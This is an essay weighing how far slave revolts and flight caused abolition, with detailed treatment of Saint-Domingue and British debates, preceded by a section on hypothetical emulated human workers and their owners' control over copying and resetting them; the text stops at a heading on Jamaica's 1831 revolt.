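# Slave revolts and resistance as causes of abolition, and whether emulated minds could resist

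## How resistance can bring about abolition, and what an emulated worker would be

In 1770 slavery was legal in every European colony in the Americas. After Brazil abolished it in 1888, it was legal nowhere in the hemisphere. Enslaved people resisted throughout that period and for more than two centuries before it. Some took up arms, but far more ran away, worked slowly, feigned illness, stole food or broke tools. Historians call the small, continual acts everyday resistance. The word "resistance" by itself covers everything from those acts to armed revolt. Historians disagree about how much resistance contributed to slavery's end.

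Early histories credited reformers with abolition. Thomas Clarkson, who campaigned against the British slave trade and then wrote the history of its abolition, pictured anti-slavery as a river of ideas that swelled until nothing could hold it back. UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural agency, has taken nearly the opposite view. Its web page on the slave trade named the captives as the first fighters for abolition, and its day of remembrance falls on 23 August, the date the great revolt in French Saint-Domingue (now Haiti) began in 1791. In *Slave Revolts and the Abolition of Slavery*, the Portuguese historian João Pedro Marques describes both views and says he thinks the second is badly overstated.

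The quarrel is partly about whether abolition would have come later, or not at all, if the enslaved had not resisted. Historians cannot answer this by studying a slave society in which no one resisted, because there does not seem to have been one. They can ask the narrower question of what the legislature or the planters would have done if one particular revolt, or one wave of flight, had not happened.

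Abolition is the legal ending of slavery in a territory, while emancipation is the freeing of people, by law or by their own action. A woman who escaped for good had emancipated herself, even if slavery remained legal around her for another fifty years. Abolition of the slave trade is separate from both. Britain banned the trade in 1807 but kept slavery into the 1830s.

### Three claims about cause

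"The slaves abolished slavery" can mean that resistance ended slavery directly. The enslaved defeated their owners or left them, and any change in the law came afterward. A historian who claims this has to show that slavery had broken down in practice before any decree abolished it.

The same words can mean that a parliament or a monarch abolished slavery, but did so sooner because of something the enslaved had done. This is hard to show, because the people deciding must have known about the resistance and been influenced by it, and there must be some reason to think that they would otherwise have waited. The claim can also be true even if campaigners or economic change were the main cause of abolition. It still matters, because the British colonies held about 800,000 enslaved people when Parliament passed the Act of 1833, and a ten-year delay would have meant ten more years of bondage for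 everyone who lived through it.

Saying that resistance brought about abolition can also mean only that resistance came before the decision to abolish slavery. This is nearly always true, because revolts and escapes occurred throughout the history of slavery, so it doesn't show that resistance caused abolition.

These readings are easy to confuse. The French historian Nelly Schmidt wrote in 2005 that every emancipation act in the French, English, Spanish, Danish and Dutch colonies was, in Marques's translation, "preceded by a more or less extended slave rebellion which precipitated the decision". Evidence that the rebellions came first is not yet evidence that they caused the decisions. Marques disputes even the order of events, unless "preceded" can mean decades or centuries earlier.

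### Five routes from resistance to freedom

For resistance to bring about abolition, something has to connect the act of a person with almost no legal standing to a change in the law, or at least to freedom in practice. Marques finds two such connections in the work of the historians he criticises: successful insurrections that created an area of freedom, and fear that spread among whites until they gave up the system. The cases show that there are more than two.

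1. *Overthrow.* The enslaved defeat the owners and hold the territory. In Saint-Domingue the revolt of 1791 led, through years of war, to an independent Haiti without slavery in 1804.
2. *Cost.* Resistance makes slavery cost more than it yields, and owners let go of it. In the months before Brazil's abolition of 1888, so many people walked off the coffee plantations of São Paulo that some planters freed the rest in the hope of keeping them as workers.
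3. *Fear.* Rulers come to believe that keeping slavery risks something worse than ending it. After the Jamaican revolt of 1831, British abolitionists warned that delay would bring another.
4. *Sympathy.* The resistance, or the owners' revenge for it, turns outsiders against slavery. White colonists wrecked mission chapels in Jamaica after that same revolt, and missionaries carried the story to the British public.
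5. *War.* The enslaved join a state that is fighting their owners. In the American Civil War hundreds of thousands of people fled to the Union army's lines, and many of the men enlisted.

Only overthrow requires the enslaved to win. A revolt that troops put down in a few weeks can still alarm a government or shock a distant public, so counting victories and defeats is a poor way to measure what resistance achieved. Many people separately deciding to leave can raise the cost of slavery without a revolt or much planning. Abolition through war depends on a conflict that the enslaved did not start and could not time.

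The routes can also work against each other. Burning estates may persuade a minister that slavery is dangerous, but it may also make a churchgoer afraid of the slaves. Fear does not reliably lead to freedom either, since a frightened ruler can send more soldiers and pass harsher laws.

Cases of overthrow support the claim that resistance ended slavery directly. Fear and sympathy work by influencing someone else's decision to abolish slavery, so they support the claim that resistance hastened abolition, unless there is good evidence that the decision would never have come otherwise. Cost and war are harder to classify. The people who reached Union lines had left their owners by their own efforts, but it took an army to protect their freedom and a constitutional amendment to extend it to all enslaved people.

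### What an emulation is

All five routes depend on ordinary facts about human workers. A planter could not copy a good worker or return a rebellious one to the state he was in a week earlier. The owner of an emulated worker might be able to do both.

An emulation is a computer model of a particular human brain, detailed enough to think and act as that person would. None exists, so any claim about resistance by emulated workers rests on assumptions. The historical cases can suggest what to look for but cannot confirm such a claim.

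*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) describes the basic method as scanning a brain's structure in detail and building software so faithful to it that the software behaves in essentially the same way. With present methods, the scanning happens after death and destroys the brain. Technicians fix the tissue chemically, cut it into slices some tens of nanometres thick and image them under an electron microscope. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a wiring map, or connectome. Modelling then adds what the map lacks: how strongly each synapse (the junction between two neurons) passes on a signal, when each neuron fires, and how the connections change with experience. A computer then runs the model step by step, while a virtual or robotic body supplies sensations and carries out actions.

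Emulating a brain requires more than imitating its behaviour. Sandberg and Bostrom define the difference formally. Let *x* be the brain's internal state, *I* the input from the senses and *f* the rule that carries the brain from one moment to the next, so that *x*(*t*+1) = *f*(*I*, *x*(*t*)). An observer sees an output, *O*(*t*) = *g*(*x*(*t*)). A simulation only has to reproduce this output, within some tolerance, while an emulation also has to reproduce *f* at some chosen level of detail. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model may capture the writer's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will probably invent one. For the same reason, a model trained on the letters of an obedient clerk would be weak evidence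 of whether the clerk would resist in captivity, whereas an emulation of the clerk should do whatever the clerk would have done.

In principle, engineers could build an emulated worker from a complete list of the brain's parts and the local rules by which they change, without understanding how the brain produces thought. In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) assumes that engineers would still lack this understanding and could make only a limited set of useful adjustments to an emulated mind. If he is right, an owner could run such a worker without being able to remove its wish to be free.

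Because the worker would be software, an owner with spare hardware could copy it exactly. The copy would have the same memories and habits up to that moment and its own experiences afterwards. An owner could also save an emulation's state and run it again from that point. Hanson thinks that emulations could afford to save a state at least every five minutes of experienced time. Carl Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) describes how an employer might use these saved states. The employer would find the moment when a worker was at peak performance, start a copy from that moment for each short task, and delete the copy when the task ended. No copy would have time to get tired, and each would have little time to build up a grievance.

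An emulation's speed is adjustable too. At 1,000 times human speed, it would live about 2.7 years in a day, and at a thousandth of human speed, less than a minute and a half. Hanson expects hardware costs to rise roughly in proportion to speed.

All of this depends on machines that somebody owns. Hardware control is the power of whoever holds the computers to start, pause, slow, copy, reset or delete the emulations on them, and no slaveholder had quite this power. The first human emulations would also be too big to run on a few stray computers. A 2026 memo on the forum LessWrong, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, estimates that running one person at ordinary speed would take 10,000 to 40,000 H100-class chips, the kind used in AI data centres. Memory is more of a limit than arithmetic, because the machine has to hold the state of every synapse, even when it is inactive.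 The estimate is rough, and better methods could lower it.

### Hanson's economy of emulated workers

Hanson offers the most detailed picture of a society in which such workers are common. He supposes that emulations become cheap, perhaps within a century, and that markets stay competitive and lightly regulated. Employers train one worker and copy it as often as they like, so wages fall to within roughly a factor of four of the cost of the hardware. Temporary copies, which end or retire after a short task, do most of the work. Emulations typically run at about 1,000 times human speed, a working day feels like perhaps twelve hours, and the economy doubles every few weeks. About a thousand originals, chosen for productivity, supply most of the labour. Hanson allows that emulations could be slaves but thinks low wages would remove most of the profit in owning them, though others dispute this.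 He also assumed that other kinds of artificial intelligence would be less than halfway to human ability when emulations arrived, which now looks doubtful. The LessWrong memo expects human-level AI first, probably within five to ten years. The scenario still helps show how copying and cheap hardware might affect labour, but it is not a reliable guide to timing.

### How far brain emulation has come

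Nobody has produced a faithful emulation of any animal. Zanichelli and colleagues found complete wiring maps of adult nervous systems only for a tiny worm, *C. elegans*, and the fruit fly. In September 2026, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced the publication of a map of the male fly's whole central nervous system, the largest such map so far. It contains about 166,700 neurons, according to *Fruit fly brain AI is real* (Popular AI, 2026), while a human brain has some 86 billion. The largest piece of human brain imaged finely enough to show synapses is about one cubic millimetre of cortex. Researchers had fully checked 104 neurons out of roughly 16,000 identified cells in it, according to Zanichelli and colleagues.

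A map is also only part of what an emulation needs. It gives the number of connections between two neurons but not their exact strength or delay, as the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) points out in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*. Recordings of living brains could fill some of those gaps, but no one has yet recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons individually and at the same time. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a Glance* (2025) identifies experimental data as the main obstacle, ahead of hardware and algorithms. The worst gap is probably learning. Most current models keep their connections fixed, and according to the LessWrong memo, a human emulation built this way might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes but could not form new memories. Such an emulation could hardly plan an escape. If the rules for learning were slightly wrong instead of missing, the result,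 according to the memo, would be someone recognisably similar to the original whose personality and emotions had drifted. That would make predictions based on the original's character less reliable.

People can easily mistake a partial model for the real thing. In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to groom itself and eats, and reports of an "uploaded" fly spread quickly. The company's own account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is more modest. The brain model has about 140,000 simplified neurons, but only a handful of their outputs reach the body, and separate controllers trained to imitate real flies control its walking. Hunger, hormones and learning are largely absent. The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* objects that a body this capable can make almost any signal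 look like behaviour.

In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill and colleagues (2026) connected the worm's wiring map to a virtual fly's body and trained an artificial network to translate between the two. The virtual fly walked highly realistically, even though the worm has no legs. So lifelike behaviour is poor evidence of a faithful emulation, and a supposed human emulation that merely talked convincingly would raise the same doubt.

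Newer work joins brain and body more carefully. *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* (许, 2026), an article in a Chinese science newspaper, describes a digital fly that researchers showed at the Society for Neuroscience meeting in November 2026. They had linked each of 96 leg muscles to the neurons that drive it. When they prompted the fly to turn, the neurons running from brain to nerve cord showed activity like that of living flies.

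Size is less of an obstacle than one might expect. The Japanese institute RIKEN has run a simulation with 45 billion neurons, and the Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* describes a model of a whole mouse cortex with about 9 million more detailed ones. Neither reproduces a particular individual's brain. In May 2026 the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* estimated three to eight years for full emulations of a fruit fly and a larval zebrafish, and "a few decades" for a human. Even that may be too optimistic for an emulated worker. According to the LessWrong memo, a forecast by Max Schons, who led the 2025 report, still ends at a generic human brain with fixed connections, which would not be any particular person and could not learn a job.

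## The Saint-Domingue revolt of 1791 and its effects abroad

King's College London's *Revolution in Haiti* notes that the revolt in Saint-Domingue, on the western side of Hispaniola, was the only one to lead directly to permanent abolition and an independent state, Haiti. But France, Spain and Britain also fought over the colony for years, and each armed enslaved men at some point. Much of the argument about Haiti is over how much the insurgents achieved themselves and how much they owed to that war.

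In 1791 Saint-Domingue had about 30,000 whites, 30,000 free people of colour and half a million enslaved people, most of them African, according to David Geggus's *The British Army and the Slave Revolt* in History Today. The free people of colour were of African or mixed descent, and many owned slaves. The colony's plantations grew about two-fifths of the world's sugar and more than half of its coffee.

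Unlike the British islands, Saint-Domingue had a free population that was already fighting itself. The size of its enslaved majority does not explain what followed. In *The Royal Navy, the British Atlantic Empire and the Abolition of the Slave Trade*, Petley (2015) writes that enslaved people also outnumbered whites by about ten to one in most of the British islands, yet colonists there had always managed to put down revolts with the help of troops and the navy.

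### From the rising to the decree of August 1793

The French Revolution had started that fight. In May 1791 the National Assembly in Paris gave full political rights to a small minority of the free people of colour, and white colonists refused to accept the decision. The colonial administration collapsed, the white colonists split into factions, and free men of colour took up arms in the name of the Rights of Man.

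On 14 August, thirty or forty elite slaves met in the north to plan a rising, and about a week later rebels began burning plantations. The historian Robin Blackburn, in History Today's *Anti-Slavery and the French Revolution*, estimates that about 30,000 people took part at first. Public Books' *How Haiti Destroyed Slavery and Led the Way to Freedom* (2024) puts the number at between 40,000 and 80,000 by the end of the year, and reports that more than 1,500 plantations had been destroyed by mid-September.

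The leaders did not demand abolition at first. Enslaved people across the colony asked for three free days a week and larger gardens. The insurgent generals called themselves soldiers of the king and claimed liberty for themselves without committing to it for everyone. They made general emancipation a condition of their support only later, when several governments were competing for that support.

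The first important law that the revolt produced in Paris ended all racial discrimination against free people of colour in the colonies, many of whom owned slaves. The Legislative Assembly passed it in April 1792 to preserve slavery. Brown University's *The civil commissions, the free people of color, and abolition (1791-1793)* recounts that one deputy, Marguerite-Élie Guadet, had argued that whites had no other way to get free people of colour to help them against the insurgents.

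Civil commissioners, among them Léger-Félicité Sonthonax and Étienne Polverel, arrived in September 1792 with 6,000 soldiers to enforce the new law. In *Sonthonax's Proclamation*, Nesbitt describes how their policy changed over the next year. They began by swearing to uphold slavery. From January 1793 they led militias of free men of colour against the insurgents, but could not mount a decisive campaign. In May they reissued the Code noir, the old royal slave law, intending to enforce its limited protections against cruelty. They had it translated into Kreyòl so that the enslaved would know these protections. By then the revolt had lasted some twenty months. France had failed to crush it, and nobody had offered the insurgents general freedom.

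Black fighters became much more valuable when France went to war with Britain and Spain early in 1793. Spain held the eastern part of the island, and the main insurgent leaders, including Toussaint Louverture, joined its side. In June the colony's new French governor, General Galbaud, tried to overthrow the French commissioners by force. On 20 June the commissioners offered freedom to the enslaved men of Cap Français, the chief town of the north, if they would fight Galbaud. The commissioners won, but some 3,000 people died and the town burned down.

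That offer did not win over the insurgents outside the town. On 11 July the commissioners extended it to the wives and children of men who had joined their side. In the north, 15,000 men voted for emancipation on 24 August, and five days later Sonthonax declared every enslaved person in the northern province free. Polverel had done the same across the west and south by the end of October, according to the encyclopedia article *Léger Félicité Sonthonax*.

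In the decree, which Macmillan's *Liberty for All?* reprints, Sonthonax admitted that he had earlier called slavery necessary for agriculture, and he appealed directly to the men fighting for Spain. The freedom he offered was narrow. He banned the whip and gave field workers a third of the plantation's profits to share, but they had to stay and work for a year, and people without land or employment could go to prison. Even this was hard to enforce. In a text from later in 1793, on the Marxists Internet Archive's *Haiti 1793*, he complained that in most of the districts "still intact" workers were submitting to the whip and people were telling them he had no right to free them. If that was typical, the decree had the least effect where the revolt had not spread.

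The war probably would not have brought emancipation without the revolt. Britain and France had been fighting in the Caribbean, on and off, for a century and a half, and neither had ever freed the enslaved population of a whole colony to win. Before the war, the revolt had produced a stalemate. Sonthonax's convictions also mattered, since he had called for abolition in a Paris journal in 1790–91. But he already held them when he reissued the Code noir in May 1793, so they cannot explain what changed by August. By then he was close to losing the colony, and the insurgents were the only large body of soldiers he could hope to win over.

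### The Convention's decree and the British invasion

Sonthonax could not legislate for France, so he sent three deputies, one black, one of mixed descent and one white, to ask Paris for a law abolishing slavery. On 4 February 1794 the National Convention, the assembly that then governed the republic, abolished slavery in all French colonies by acclamation. The French Revolution was in its most radical phase, and the Convention's members were less concerned with protecting property than before. They also saw emancipation as a way to fight Britain, and Georges Danton told them that "Pitt and his plots are done for," meaning the British prime minister. British troops had begun landing on the French islands with the help of royalist planters, and freed slaves could form an army that the republic could not have sent from Europe.

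Two historians of the period mainly credit the insurgents with abolition. Dubois, in *Slave Emancipation and the Limits of Citizenship during the French Revolution*, writes that they took up the republic's language of rights and brought about the decree. Gauthier, in *La Révolution de Saint-Domingue ou la conquête de l'égalité de l'épiderme (1789-1804)*, argues that the insurrection led to abolition in the colony in 1793 and then won the Convention's support. The order of events fits their view, since the Convention confirmed a freedom that its officials had already conceded, in a colony where it had no means of restoring slavery.

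The vote in Paris to abolish slavery still mattered to the people it freed. According to Nesbitt, Louverture kept fighting the French until news of the vote reached the island in the summer of 1794, because a commissioner's decree meant little without the agreement of Paris. Public Books credits Louverture's army with forcing the emancipation of 1793, but he was still fighting the French that year, so this can be true only in the sense that he helped to force it as their enemy.

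The British landed in September 1793 and stayed for five years. Geggus describes in *The British Invasion* how planters welcomed them as protectors of their property. Slavery went on as before in the districts of Jérémie and Arcahaie but collapsed in the rest of the occupied zone. The British recruited at least 7,000 slaves as soldiers but made little headway against Louverture and André Rigaud, a general from the free coloured population. By the middle of 1796 the government in London had accepted that it could not win, but it kept its troops there for two more years because it feared how a withdrawal would affect the enslaved people of its own colonies.

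Estimates of the British dead differ widely. *Yellow Fever in the 1790s* (Geggus 1979) is based on regimental and garrison returns. *The Cost of Pitt's Caribbean Campaigns, 1793–1798* (Geggus 1983) identifies the sources of several of the larger figures.

| Estimate | Who gives it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 7,500 | Neil Cantlie, historian of army medicine | Saint-Domingue |
| 12,700 | Geggus, from army returns | Soldiers in Saint-Domingue, 1793–98, with another 2,500 or so seamen |
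| 30,000 | Pamphile de Lacroix, 1819 | Saint-Domingue |
| 45,000 | Colonel Malenfant, 1814 | White soldiers in Saint-Domingue |
| 50,000 | John Fortescue, historian of the British army | Soldiers and seamen in the whole West Indies |
| 90,000 | Blackburn, in History Today | Losses in the whole Caribbean, 1793–1801 |
| Nearly 100,000 | A 1974 textbook by Roy Augier | Losses in the whole West Indies, 1794–98 |

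Cantlie's figure is close to the 7,530 the government reported to Parliament, but that report covered only the period up to September 1796, and Geggus thinks the true number by then was nearer 9,000. The two largest figures are for men "lost" and probably include invalids, since the traditional account is that the forces discharged as many men as died. Geggus's count is the best available for Saint-Domingue itself, but it is not exact because few returns survive for the last two years.

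About 95 per cent of these men died of disease, mainly yellow fever, and very few in battle. Mosquitoes carry the virus, and anyone who survives infection is immune for life. Most long-standing residents had already had it, but regiments newly arrived from Europe had not, and they were crowded into port towns. The 82nd Foot shrank from 989 men to about 30 in three years.

The armies of Louverture and Rigaud, as well as mosquito-borne disease, freed Saint-Domingue. Before the Revolution, the French garrison lost only about 6 per cent of its men a year, compared with 50 to 75 per cent for most of the British regiments. Losses rose because the war brought in dense crowds of newcomers, who were badly housed, fed and nursed. Britain had to keep sending newcomers because it could not defeat the two armies.

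### The restoration of 1802

Emancipation came to Guadeloupe from Paris in June 1794, when the commissioner Victor Hugues landed with the Convention's decree, and many enslaved people joined his force (Gott, 2020, *Slaves and Free Coloureds in the French Islands of the Caribbean*). He arrived with about 1,200 men to face 4,000 British troops, and the British were gone by December. Hugues ran the island until 1798 under a regime that Dubois calls "Republican racism", which required the new citizens to serve the nation as plantation workers or soldiers. The decree never took effect in nearby Martinique, which the British held.

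By 1801 Louverture governed Saint-Domingue almost independently. He had expelled France's agents and signed treaties with Britain while insisting he was loyal. Napoleon, now in power, meant to remove him and restore slavery. Peace with Britain allowed a French fleet to cross the Atlantic unopposed. The historian Philippe Girard describes more than 8,000 troops and 12,000 sailors boarding at a single port in November 1801, with other squadrons preparing from Cádiz to Le Havre. General Charles Leclerc, Napoleon's brother-in-law, commanded the expedition, which reached the colony at the end of January 1802.

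The French expedition went well at first. Many of Louverture's officers changed sides, and in June the French lured him to a meeting, arrested him and shipped him to France, where he died in prison the next year. Several thousand fighters still held out. Napoleon's forces meanwhile restored slavery in Guadeloupe after hard fighting against black soldiers. When it became clear from this that he planned to do the same in Saint-Domingue, most of Leclerc's black and mixed-race soldiers turned against the French.

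Leclerc's army lost nearly 25,000 of its 35,000 men in nine months, according to Geggus. Disease killed many of them, but the army's battle losses were also relatively severe, unlike those of the British. War between France and Britain resumed in May 1803, ending the safe crossing that the expedition had relied on. Louverture's successor, Jean-Jacques Dessalines, won the last major battle, at Vertières, in November 1803 and declared the independence of Haiti on 1 January 1804. The constitution of 1805 abolished slavery for ever.

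Saint-Domingue and Guadeloupe had lived under the same decree and faced the same government, so the decree cannot explain why only Saint-Domingue stayed free. Its people had been fighting for more than two years before Paris freed anybody, and by 1802 they had a large army with its own commanders. Guadeloupe was a much smaller island, and a French commissioner had built its army. Its people also had no warning that France would restore slavery. The soldiers who lost there in 1802 warned Saint-Domingue, and their warning probably decided the war there. Slavery in Guadeloupe lasted until France abolished it again in 1848.

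### The quarrel over Haiti's effect abroad

The revolt freed those of Saint-Domingue's approximately half a million enslaved people who survived thirteen years of war. Whether it also brought freedom nearer for people elsewhere is much less certain. Several leading historians of slavery set out their positions in a 2001 volume edited by Geggus. *Sheller on Geggus* (Sheller, 2003) reviews the volume, and *The Tardy Triumphs of a Cautious Policy* (Keane-Dawes, 2015) also summarises it.

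Blackburn argues that the revolt had a large effect abroad. He treats Haiti as the first great breakthrough against slavery and the French defeat there as a defeat for every slaveholding power. In his account, the French and Haitian revolutions made each other more radical, and black victories helped campaigns elsewhere. He cites the emancipation laws passed by New York in 1799 and New Jersey in 1804, and the revival of the British campaign against the slave trade at the same time. He also stresses Haiti's help to Simón Bolívar, who was fighting to free South America from Spain. In 1816 the Haitian government backed Bolívar's expedition in return for his promise to free the slaves, and several hundred Haitian soldiers went with him.

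Seymour Drescher doubts nearly all of this. He argues that some changes that historians attribute to Haiti had started before 1791 and that others were soon reversed. He asks, "Was the Haitian tail really wagging the British Lion?" He thinks other slaves could not forget Haiti's example but could not repeat it either.

The dates of emancipation laws in the northern American states support Drescher on timing. Pennsylvania passed a law in 1780 freeing the children of enslaved mothers once they grew up, and Rhode Island and Connecticut followed in 1784, so New York and New Jersey came late in a series of such laws that began before the revolt. The federal ban on importing slaves also had an earlier origin, since the Constitution of 1787 had set 1808 as its likely date. Denmark decided in March 1792 to end its slave trade mostly because it thought Britain and France were about to end theirs.

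Bolívar's case supports Blackburn's argument better, because Haiti gave him specific help in return for a specific promise. Emancipation came more slowly than admirers of the bargain suggest. The 1821 law in Bolívar's Gran Colombia freed only children born afterwards to enslaved mothers, and Venezuela did not abolish slavery until 1854, although Public Books states that enslaved people in Gran Colombia had achieved their liberty by 1821.

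The same essay makes the boldest claim for Haiti, that it set off a series of abolitions from Mexico in the 1820s to Brazil in 1888. Its evidence is mostly the order of the dates. It explains the long gaps by slaveholders' racist determination to keep slavery. That may well be right, but no date could then count against the claim, because any delay can be attributed to slaveholders' resistance.

David Brion Davis and Geggus hold views between those of Blackburn and Drescher. Davis thinks the revolution may have hastened abolition in some respects and delayed it in others. He credits it with limiting the spread of plantation slavery in Trinidad and the Guianas, and he emphasises what it meant to African Americans such as Frederick Douglass. Geggus is more sceptical. He grants Haiti great symbolic importance but finds that the rumours of emancipation that set off later slave revolts came more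 often from news of European abolitionists than from Haiti's example. He adds that slave resistance did not necessarily advance emancipation.

Jamaican slaves were singing about the revolt within a month of its outbreak, and it inspired some later rebels, including José Antonio Aponte, who led a conspiracy in Havana in 1812. But inspiring a conspiracy is very different from bringing about abolition, which most slave revolts did not do.

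### The British slave trade, 1792–1807

Britain's abolition of the slave trade in 1807 is the best test of the claim, because ministers and members of Parliament argued about Saint-Domingue at length. Even a clear result would apply only to the trade, not to slavery itself.

Tens of thousands of Britons signed petitions against the slave trade in 1788, three years before the revolt, so the revolt did not start the British campaign. *Ending the Slave Trade* (Morgan, 2010) argues that the revolt first helped the campaign, then set it back for a decade, then helped it again.

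The revolt's first effect, which was brief, was to give abolitionists a new argument against the slave trade. They said that the rising had followed a great influx of captives from Africa and that Britain risked the same disaster by importing more. Keane-Dawes shows that an anonymous pamphlet of 1792 made this its main argument while assuring planters that emancipation was not the goal. Pitt told the Commons that such imports "may annihilate in a single day the industry of a hundred years". That year the Commons voted by a large majority to end the trade from 1796, but the House of Lords did not confirm the vote.

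The campaign then stalled, as reports of massacre and economic ruin in Saint-Domingue drove away sympathisers and, after 1793, supporting anything the French radicals favoured looked like treason. William Wilberforce, who led the campaign in Parliament, complained that the Jacobins' support for abolition was hurting the cause. In 1796 Henry Dundas, the minister running the war, argued that ending the trade would lead enslaved people in the British islands to expect more and revolt to get it. Parliament voted down every motion Wilberforce brought during the war with revolutionary France.

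It is hard to say how much of that lost decade was due to the revolt, because the revolt, the Terror in Paris and the war overlapped. An older obstacle was the fear that abolition would strengthen France at sea. Long-distance trade trained the sailors whom the navy took in wartime, and Saint-Domingue was the richest part of France's trade. Opponents of abolition pointed out that the French government was paying its merchants to carry slaves, and argued that if Britain gave up the slave trade, France would expand its own and gain sea power. Seven senior naval officers told a Commons inquiry in 1790 that the trade should continue.

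The insurgents did more than any abolitionist to defeat that argument. By 1804 they had taken France's chief sugar colony and destroyed the army sent to recover it. Morgan writes that independence made abolition of the slave trade seem more necessary, because it set an example of violent self-liberation, and also less risky, because France could no longer step in. *The Times* changed sides on abolition. The risk fell mainly because the revolt had ruined Britain's main competitor, so Britain stood to lose less from reform. Fear of revolt and sympathy for the rebels had little to do with it. British naval power also reduced the risk. The victory at Trafalgar in 1805 would have limited French trade whoever held Saint-Domingue, and by 1807 the French fleet had shrunk to its smallest size.

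The Act of 1806 stopped British merchants from supplying slaves to foreign colonies and to territories captured in the war, which by Morgan's figures ended about three-quarters of the British slave trade. Abolitionists presented it as a war measure, arguing that Britain would probably have to hand back the conquered islands at the peace and should not build up its competitors in the meantime. This argument about rivals could win votes for ending most of the trade even from people who did not fear a slave revolt.

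Fear mattered more in the debate over the rest of the trade. Petley finds this fear in the words of several ministers and officials. In 1804 Edward Cooke, under-secretary for the colonies, wrote to the governor of Jamaica that a free black government in Saint-Domingue "may be always dangerous" and that people born into slavery in Jamaica would be less dangerous than new arrivals from Africa. The colonial secretary, Earl Camden, made the same argument in 1805. In February 1807 the prime minister, Lord Grenville, warned the Lords that "the danger is at your own door". They passed his bill by 100 votes to 34.

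This is good evidence that fear was part of the official case for the bill, but weaker evidence that it carried the vote. Grenville already thought the trade a monstrous injustice and needed practical arguments for a House that had blocked the abolitionists for years, so his speech shows what he expected to persuade the peers. Cooke had no vote to win with his letter, but he too was trying to persuade his reader, a governor, to accept a bill that Cooke expected to pass anyway.

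Claudius Fergus, whose work Keane-Dawes builds on, nevertheless treats the struggles of the enslaved as a primary cause of the Act. By contrast, the advocacy group Animal Charity Evaluators reports a historical consensus that the threat of uprisings played no major role in 1807, and adds that opponents of abolition invoked the threat far more than supporters did. Fergus's work alone shows that "consensus" is too strong. Dundas's speech of 1796 partly supports the point about opponents, but by 1804 ministers were using the same fear to argue for ending the trade.

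Saint-Domingue probably did help bring about the votes of 1806 and 1807, mostly by weakening France, but it is less clear whether it made abolition of the slave trade come earlier than it otherwise would have. Morgan cites a report that in 1792 the main body of West India planters and merchants would have accepted an end to the trade if the Commons had set the date at 1800 instead of 1796. Without the revolt and the war, Britain might have ended the trade well before 1807. But abolition also faced obstacles unrelated to Saint-Domingue. The king opposed the measure, and Pitt, according to Blackburn, would not risk his government for it.

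Cooke and Camden wanted to end the trade in order to make slavery safer. But in 1807 the government did free the 10,000 slaves serving in the West India Regiments. Britain had begun buying slaves as soldiers because white troops were dying so fast in the Caribbean.

### Sugar, coffee and the growth of slavery elsewhere

The collapse of Saint-Domingue's exports raised sugar and coffee prices, and planters from Cuba to Brazil wanted more enslaved Africans to work their unused land. Morgan calls the colony's destruction an immense boost to plantation slavery. The British islands gained early, producing about 60 per cent of the world's sugar and half of its coffee in the first decade of the nineteenth century. South Carolina reopened its slave trade in December 1803, expecting to sell captives in the lands of the Louisiana Purchase, which Napoleon had given up after his failure in Saint-Domingue.

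After Britain and the United States left the slave trade, it grew in the south. About three million Africans, a quarter of all those taken across the Atlantic on slave ships, arrived after 1807, mainly in Brazil. Refugees from Saint-Domingue brought capital and plantation skills to their new homes. According to one of the essays that Sheller reviews, the leading families of Cuba and Puerto Rico could have diversified their economies with free labour but chose intensive slave plantations. Fear of a race war then made them reluctant to break with Spain.

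Three million is six times the number of people enslaved in Saint-Domingue in 1791, but it does not settle whether the revolt did more harm than good, because nobody knows how many of those voyages would have happened anyway. Europeans would have wanted more sugar and coffee with or without a revolt. French traders had brought some 900,000 captives to Saint-Domingue in a century, and its population was the fastest growing in the Caribbean. If the colony had survived, its planters would have bought many of the people who were instead taken to Cuba and Brazil. Geggus plays down the revolution's part in both the spread of plantations and the end of slavery.

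Blackburn suggests that Haiti sped up the division of the Atlantic world into slave and non-slave zones, hastening the end of slavery where slaveholders were weak and rallying them where they were strong. That fits the broad pattern, though New York and New Jersey might have followed Pennsylvania toward abolition even without Haiti's influence. Cuba did not abolish slavery until 1886, and in the Americas only Brazil kept it longer.

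## Jamaica's Baptist War of 1831 and the British Act of 1833

Three large revolts broke out in Britain's Caribbean colonies after the Act of 1807: in Barbados in 1816, in Demerara in 1823 and in Jamaica at the end of 1831. Historians who think that resistance hastened British abolition rely mainly on the Jamaican revolt, because Parliament abolished slavery twenty months after it began.

About 4,000 enslaved people rebelled in Barbados at Easter 1816, according to *The Demerara Rebellion of 1823*. Abolitionists were then pressing for a register of every enslaved person in the colonies, to stop planters from hiding illegal imports, and a rumour had spread among the enslaved that registration would free them. Militia and regular troops crushed the revolt within days and executed many of the rebels. In Britain the planters' allies blamed the abolitionists, and Wilberforce postponed his registration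 bill. The colonies passed their own registration laws, and London set up a central register in 1819. The revolt does not appear to have brought emancipation nearer.

In 1823 the British government adopted amelioration, a policy of improving the treatment of enslaved people without freeing them. When news of it reached Demerara, now part of Guyana, many enslaved people there believed that the king had freed them and that their owners were hiding it. At least 9,000 rose that August. *The Demerara Rebellion of 1823* describes the revolt as something close to a strike. Troops killed well over a hundred of them. Colonists blamed the missionaries, as Haigh recounts in *Dissenting Missionaries, Public Opinion and the Campaign Against British Colonial Slavery, 1831-1834* (2019). A court martial condemned John Smith of the London Missionary Society for inciting the revolt, and he died in prison.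 The revolt embarrassed British abolitionists at first, but Smith's death gave them a martyr. In 1824 the Commons debated his trial at length but voted down a motion of censure, and slavery continued for another ten years.

### Samuel Sharpe's plan

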